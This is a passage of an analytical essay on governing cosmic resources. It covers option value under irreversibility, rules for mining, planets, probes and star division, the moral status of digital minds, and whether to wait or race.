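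Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that the leading powers drop a rule or reinterpret it beyond recognition. The rule then has a 67% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI makes settlement possible in 20 years, and the upheaval has an 80% chance of ending any rule still in force, the chance of surviving both kinds of washout is again about 13%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a short wait for settlement does not by itself make early rules more likely to matter. Even a 13% chance of survival could be important if the rule determined who held the stars.

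The Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave on one year's notice. Building a swarm of solar collectors would take decades by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, so a country planning to seize the Sun's output could legally withdraw long before it finished, though its notice would warn rivals. If a technological leap put one power ahead, it would have strong reason to abandon a duty to share but little reason to abandon the principle that miners own what they extract, so that principle would be more likely to last.

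## Which resource decisions need answers about value first

Governments will have to write rules for space while people still disagree about what its resources should be used for. Environmental economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on land whose natural value nobody yet knew. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that keeping an option open has extra value when a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more, a result called the irreversibility effect. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

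### What waiting adds

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the effect with a forest that people can keep or clear for farming over two periods. If they clear it in the first period, they cannot restore it in the second. If they keep it, they will know by the second period whether it is valuable, for example because it contains useful genetic information. The table uses the OECD's totals for people who keep the forest at first. The even odds and the 200 for clearing at once are invented to complete the example.

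| | Forest proves valuable | Forest proves ordinary | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep it for ever | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Keep it now, then choose | 320 | 140 | 230 |

A planner who must choose today between clearing the forest and keeping it for ever will clear it, since 200 is more than 190. A planner who can wait will keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, and will get 230 on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures what learning adds:

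option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

"Keep" and "clear" are the two choices in the second period, and E is the average over what the planner might discover. The result is 230 − 190 = 40. This quantity can never be negative, because at worst the planner learns nothing useful and makes the same choice she would have made anyway.

The whole 40 depends on learning. If the second period had only a one in four chance of bringing an answer, waiting would be worth 190 + 40/4 = 200, no better than clearing at once. The chance of learning also matters for decisions about the stars, because centuries of moral argument might leave people as divided as before. Economic models can include uncertainty about values as well as facts. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives an option value from uncertainty about people's future preferences, and finds that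 under some conditions it has the same effect as a lower discount rate. But a change in preferences is not always an improvement, and deliberation has option value only if people expect to choose better after it.

The case for waiting has other limits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people did. If people can learn how a space settlement turns out only by founding one, a small trial might teach them more than waiting. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's example, postponing climate policy avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption over time.

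The option value may also be small compared with the value of the resource itself. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more.

### Four tests for a decision

The economists' conditions and the worry about lock-in suggest four tests for any decision about cosmic resources:

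1. Can anyone undo it, and at what cost?
2. What does waiting cost?
3. Does the right choice differ between plausible moral views?
4. Could a later holder of the resource correct it?

Some decisions that cannot be undone can still be corrected. Nobody can rebuild a planet after turning it into solar collectors, but a later owner can use the collectors for something better. A decision needs answers about value first if people cannot undo it, moral views differ on it, and no later owner could correct it. How much people can settle before acting then depends on how much would be lost by waiting.

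The tests and the verdicts in the table are inferences. The sources supply many of the facts but do not sort the decisions this way.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of waiting | Do moral views disagree? | Can a later holder correct it? | Least to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date of expansion | A delay, yes. A departure, no | One part in 5.5 billion a year, plus background risk | Yes, even on whether to go | Yes, if people have waited | For a short delay, only how dangerous waiting is |
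| Extracting lunar and asteroid material | Ice and untouched sites, no | Lost income, and lost ground if rivals mine | Little at small scale | Yes, while most material remains | The scale at which everyone gains a claim |
| Dismantling a planet | No | Tiny for the cosmos, large in a race for power | Yes | The energy, yes. The planet, no | Whether an untouched planet has worth of its own, and who controls the energy |
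| Launching probes | No | As for the start date, plus the risk that rivals go first | Yes | Only if the probes obey later instructions | Who may authorise a launch and instruct the probes |
| Goals that probes carry | Not once the probes act on them | Almost none for distant galaxies if probes await instructions | Yes, sharply | Only if the goals allow it | What is forbidden, and whether digital minds count |
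| Rule for dividing star systems | Hardly, once owners can defend them | Bargaining gets harder as a leader emerges | Yes | Each owner, for its own stars only | Who has a claim |
| What the resources finally make | Energy spent and lives created, no | About a ten-billionth of a star's lifetime light a year | Yes, sharply | Yes, for whatever is left | Which uses are intolerable, and whether digital minds count |
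| A permanent treaty | No, by design | The protection it would have given | Yes, on most terms | No | How to amend it, and who is a party |

People who disagree about whether to expand into space can still agree to wait for a while. A total utilitarian wants expansion to begin soon, and someone with a suffering-focused view may want it never to begin. But on Ord's figures, neither gains or loses much if intergalactic settlement starts a century late, apart from whatever risk the century brings. The exception is someone who cares only about existing people and thinks that some of them might live to benefit. Most of what those people could gain would presumably come from medicine and from resources in the solar system, and both would remain available during a pause limited to other stars.

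### Mines and planets

A single lunar mine would pass the tests. It would destroy little that matters to most moral views, and a government could tax the profits if they went to the wrong people. But a harmless amount of mining can soon become a decisive amount. If miners had taken one part in 100,000 of the easily reached material and the total doubled every two years, they would reach 1% in 20 years and take everything in another 13. A rule that started to apply at 1% would therefore leave little time to negotiate the next one. To avoid negotiating twice, Forethought recommends norms for small-scale uses that would still work well at large scale. For instance, letting a company keep whatever it extracts has little effect when it applies to a few tonnes of ice, but would have an immense effect if it applied to the asteroid belt.

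Dismantling Mercury fails more clearly. Preservationists would lose something that nobody could restore, and whoever owned the collectors might outgrow every rival. But miners could take only part of the planet. If all of Mercury would make a full swarm of collectors, a thousandth of it would make enough to capture two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Mining that much rock evenly would remove a layer about 1.5 kilometres deep from the whole surface. Miners could instead dig 15 kilometres down over a tenth of the surface and leave the rest untouched.

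Whether this is an acceptable compromise depends on why someone values the planet. A geologist who wants to preserve a record of the early solar system might accept it, but someone who thinks Mercury should remain whole would not. Governments therefore have to decide, before the digging starts, whether untouched planets have value of their own. They also have to decide who will control the energy, because the first controller may be able to prevent any later change. They can leave open what the energy is for, since later owners can change that.

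### Probes and their instructions

A launch is irreversible in practice, but its consequences depend mostly on the probe's goals. If the probe is designed to claim a galaxy and wait for instructions, people can keep debating what is valuable after it leaves. Before launch, they only have to decide who may send the instructions, what the probe does if none arrive, and what it must never do.

Even a short list of prohibitions depends on answers to larger questions. Forethought's proposal for a guardian AI on every probe includes a universal code with three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. People of nearly every moral view would accept the rule against destroying the universe. But the property rule has no content until people have decided how to divide the stars, and a guardian cannot enforce the rule about suffering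 unless its makers have decided which beings can suffer.

Forethought accepts that launches might have to wait until people have reflected enough to decide on the rules, and adds that it may be better to delay expansion until technology is nearly mature. If the division of the stars were still in dispute, a narrower code might also be enough, under which the guardian stopped anyone from settling unassigned stars. This would replace a decision about ownership with a temporary reserve, but people would still have to decide who could end it.

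### What the stars are finally for

The final use of the resources is usually one of the easier decisions to correct, so it may not need the most complete answers about value, even though moral views differ most about it. A civilisation that uses a star badly for a thousand years wastes about a ten-millionth of the star's lifetime light. If the owners are still free to change their minds, they can use almost all of the light well.

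Creating minds is the exception. If a settlement runs a trillion digital workers for a thousand years before anyone asks whether they are conscious, and they turn out to have been miserable, the result is 10¹⁵ years of miserable life. A total utilitarian would consider this about as bad as losing the same amount of happy life by waiting, which is a ten-millionth of the star's potential. On views where later happiness cannot make up for earlier misery, creating the workers was much worse than waiting. And once the workers exist, their owners cannot simply switch the star to another use, because the workers might have a right to go on living.

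Asking the digital minds may not settle whether they matter morally. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two commercial pressures on how AI systems present themselves. Customers will pay for companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. Companies also have a reason to train their systems to deny being conscious or to say they prefer to serve, whatever the truth. The systems' reports would then be poor evidence either way.

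Before creating digital minds in large numbers, people need a working answer to whether those minds matter morally, though they do not need to know what the best possible future looks like. The working answer could perhaps give digital minds the benefit of the doubt.

### Choosing a rule for dividing star systems

The rule for dividing star systems fails the tests most seriously, because owners who can defend their stars may keep them indefinitely and correct only their own mistakes. Forethought expects the default to be a finders-keepers rule, which it calls "seizers keepers", and thinks this could squander almost all of the resources' potential value. It does not propose a replacement, but it lists questions that any rule would have to answer:

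- Do future generations have a claim, and do past ones?
- Do digital people?
- What about people who do not want to own distant stars?
- How much should become nature reserves?
- How much should individuals own, and how much should people govern together?

Each person's share depends greatly on how the stars are divided and how many are within reach. *If stars were given out today* calculates the shares if stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. If only the Milky Way's 100 billion stars were available, people would get one star for about every $4,500 they own. Elon Musk, with $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million stars. Equal shares would give everyone alive about 12. If settlers could use the whole affectable universe, dividing by wealth would give people 4.4 million stars per dollar, so someone with $1,000 would get more than four billion.

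*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a permanent underclass would be very bad even if the poor kept their property and inequality stopped growing. Whether that is right depends partly on whether people would mind having less than others when there are enough stars to give everyone all they can use. Even if they wouldn't mind, the division affects how the stars are used, because a person who owns 100 million stars decides what to do with all of them.

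Whether value is linear in resources also affects how to divide them well. For someone with linear values, twice as many galaxies are twice as good. Suppose group A has linear values, and group B gets 99% of everything it could want from 1% of the galaxies. An equal split gives A half of what it wants and B nearly all. If B takes 1% and A takes 99%, each gets 99% of what it wants. But if planners asked each group what it valued, B would have an incentive to claim linear values too.

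Planners could avoid that problem by starting with equal shares and letting the groups trade before any probes left. B could trade almost all of its galaxies for things it wanted more, such as the nearest stars, and nobody would have to decide for everyone whether value is linear.

*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the view that there is a limit to how good outcomes can be but not to how bad they can be. Someone with that view has little use for extra galaxies but fears what others will do with theirs. She should be willing to give up most of her share in return for an enforceable ban on cruelty everywhere else. The authority that divides the stars would need the power to enforce this ban, so a rule that gave every owner complete freedom would prevent the trade she most wants.

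Trade cannot settle who has a claim in the first place, because people without a share have nothing to offer. The parties must at least agree on that, and they might limit the damage from a wrong answer by dividing only part of space at first. One suggestion in the discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* is to allocate the space within 1,000 light years of Earth now, and more distant regions later in successive shells of the same depth. The first shell holds roughly ten million stars, or one in 10,000 of those in the Milky Way. If settlers advanced at a tenth of light speed, people would have about 10,000 years to reconsider the rule before anyone reached the next shell.

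But probes can fly past the first shell to distant galaxies, so the plan works only if everyone accepts a ban on longer journeys. Whoever did best in the first shell might also dominate the negotiations over the second. A rule could instead let each generation allocate 1% of whatever remained. After ten generations, 90% would still be unallocated, and after a hundred, 37%.

*On owning galaxies* argues that the future is unlikely to look like any of this. It calls the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies unimaginative, because present property rights may not survive such an upheaval. If they don't, a rule based on present wealth could be useless as well as unfair. A rule that the strongest powers had their own reasons to follow might work better, but it would also have to hold when different powers became the strongest.

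### When permanence is the point

The case for answering questions about value first is clearest for a treaty that no party can ever leave, but a weaker country may need this kind of treaty most. AI systems built to enforce the treaty, including what Forethought calls third-party "treaty bots", could keep it in force even if both countries came to regret it.

Suppose a permanent treaty is worth 100 if its terms turn out well and 20 if they turn out badly, with even odds, so it is worth 60 on average. A temporary treaty that the parties could correct after learning more would be worth 100, unless it first collapsed into a war that left them with nothing. The temporary treaty is better if the chance of collapse is below 40%. These figures are invented and ignore what happens during the first term, but they show that permanence can be the right choice when a temporary treaty would probably end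 in war.

The fear of collapse is greatest when one side is about to become much stronger, because a leader's promise to share the stars gives little assurance if the leader can cancel it after winning. Forethought argues that sharing would still be in the leader's interest, since 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is true for group B above, which would get more than 99% of what it wants from a guaranteed 80%, but group A, with linear values, would be indifferent. Countries therefore have to consider whether their rivals' values are linear, because a linear rival has less reason to keep the peace for a guaranteed share.

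The best compromise may be to make only the protections permanent. The parties could permanently bind themselves not to seize each other's resources or remove each other's votes, and let the rules about how to use space expire. This split is an inference from Forethought's case for temporary commitments. The protections would still have to define who counts as a party, and if that definition left out digital minds, a permanent treaty could exclude most of the people who ever live.

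### Fair procedures and settled values

People can agree on a fair way to decide without agreeing on the right decision. Two countries might accept the same voting rule for a future council on star systems, even though one expects the council to fill the galaxy and the other expects it to leave most stars alone. Agreeing on a procedure is much easier than agreeing on values, and for most of the decisions above, an agreed procedure is enough to start with.

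Agreement on a procedure for deciding how to use cosmic resources may also be easier to reach early. Forethought points out that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AI transforms the economy, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A country that does not know whether it will lead has a reason to want fair treatment for those who fall behind, but it loses that reason once it is clearly ahead. The irreversibility effect is a reason to wait for better answers about value, but waiting to agree on a procedure would probably make fairness harder to achieve. Countries should therefore try to agree on the procedure early and leave questions of value until later.

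Any procedure leaves three questions of value open. One is who takes part. Forethought notes that giving each AI instance one vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. If a company ran a million digital people and doubled their number every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans in 13 months. Denying digital people any vote would avoid this, but would be a grave injustice if they were conscious. One compromise might be to give each family of copies a fixed number of votes regardless of its size, but people would then have to decide when two copies had become different enough to count as separate families.

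Another question is whether the procedure should combine people's preferences or their judgements about what is right, a distinction Forethought draws. Suppose that 60% of voters would prefer to own private galaxies, but 70% judge that most galaxies should go to whatever does the most good. The two methods would then give opposite results.

The third decision is what no vote may authorise. A fair procedure could still approve a galaxy of torture, so it needs limits that hold whatever the outcome of the vote. Most moral views would accept a ban on extreme and pointless suffering, but few would agree on a longer list, and each added ban would bring the dispute about values back into the procedure.

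A procedure also has to say whether different bodies should take different decisions. MacAskill suggests that the value of the future may be the product of how well people do on several separate challenges, so that one bad failure makes the total low even if the rest go well. If three bodies take one such decision each, and each independently has an even chance of getting it right, the chance that all three are right is 12.5%. A single body that has a 40% chance of getting all three right, and otherwise gets all three wrong, would do better, even though it is less reliable on each decision. MacAskill gives several reasons for caution about acting on this argument, including that people who seek power may be wrong about how well they would use it. The argument supports coordination between the bodies more than it supports a single ruler, because three bodies that share what they learn can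 also become right or wrong together.

### If waiting already takes sides

A critic could say that when a decision is postponed, whatever default applies in the meantime favours somebody's values. Leaving stars unsettled gives preservationists what they want, and leaving launches unregulated favours whoever has the most rockets. Even drafts written to start a discussion may end up deciding it. *Carving up the future* argues that negotiators in a hurry could borrow language from documents that people write now, or treat them as Schelling points, options that people settle on because each expects the others to. It adds that the documents companies use to guide their AI systems may already contain large assumptions about who will govern the future.

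The critic is right that no default is neutral, but defaults differ in how much people lose if their view turns out to be right. If everyone left distant stars alone for 10,000 years, a total utilitarian would lose about two parts in a million of the galaxies and one part in a million of a star's light, setting background risk aside. If settlers used the stars at once, a preservationist would permanently lose whatever the settlers used. A temporary reserve therefore makes the largest possible regret much smaller, though this comparison is an inference and measures each view's loss as a share of what its holders value.

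The same reasoning does not justify staying silent about who owns the stars. If governments say nothing, the default is "seizers keepers", where whoever seizes a star system keeps it, and that would be hard to correct. Governments that want to leave open how the stars are divided would have to announce in advance that they will recognise no claims to other star systems until they have agreed on a rule.

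### If those who wait lose their say

A harder objection is that if careful people wait, careless people will claim the stars first. Forethought compares the solar system to the land Russia gained between the mid-1500s and 1900, when better military technology helped it grow about 50 times larger. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. In space, a country could gain a similar advantage without attacking anyone or making any other country poorer.

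The effect of a delay depends on how fast industry grows. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of five years to build a collector is extremely conservative, and that a one-year head start would be decisive. A one-year lead puts the leader only 15% ahead if industry doubles every five years, but ahead by a factor of 4,096 if it doubles every month. The comment concludes that no such gap will open because every group with the technology will start at once. That would keep the race close, but nobody would be willing to pause.

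Suppose a careful group would get 60% of the best possible value from its stars if it deliberated first and 30% if it rushed, while a hasty group would get 10% either way. If both groups start at the same time, whether now or later, they split the stars evenly. If only one waits, the other takes them all.

| | Hasty group waits | Hasty group rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful group waits** | 35% | 10% |
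| **Careful group rushes** | 30% | 20% |

The careful group does more good by waiting than by rushing only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the hasty group will wait too. The threshold falls if deliberation gains more. If the careful group would reach 80% instead of 60% after deliberating, it would need to be only 40% sure. A verifiable agreement to wait is therefore worth more than a private decision to do so.

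The objection is strongest for solar energy and for probes, where one group can act alone and take resources that others leave unclaimed. It is much weaker for a permanent treaty, which no country can sign by itself, and for the final use of a star, because an owner can delay that choice and still keep the star. A careful group that distrusts its rivals could build collectors as quickly as they do, launch nothing unless they launch, and leave the goals of its probes open to later instruction. That would protect its influence without committing it to an answer about value, but its rivals would see its fleet growing and could not see that it was holding back.
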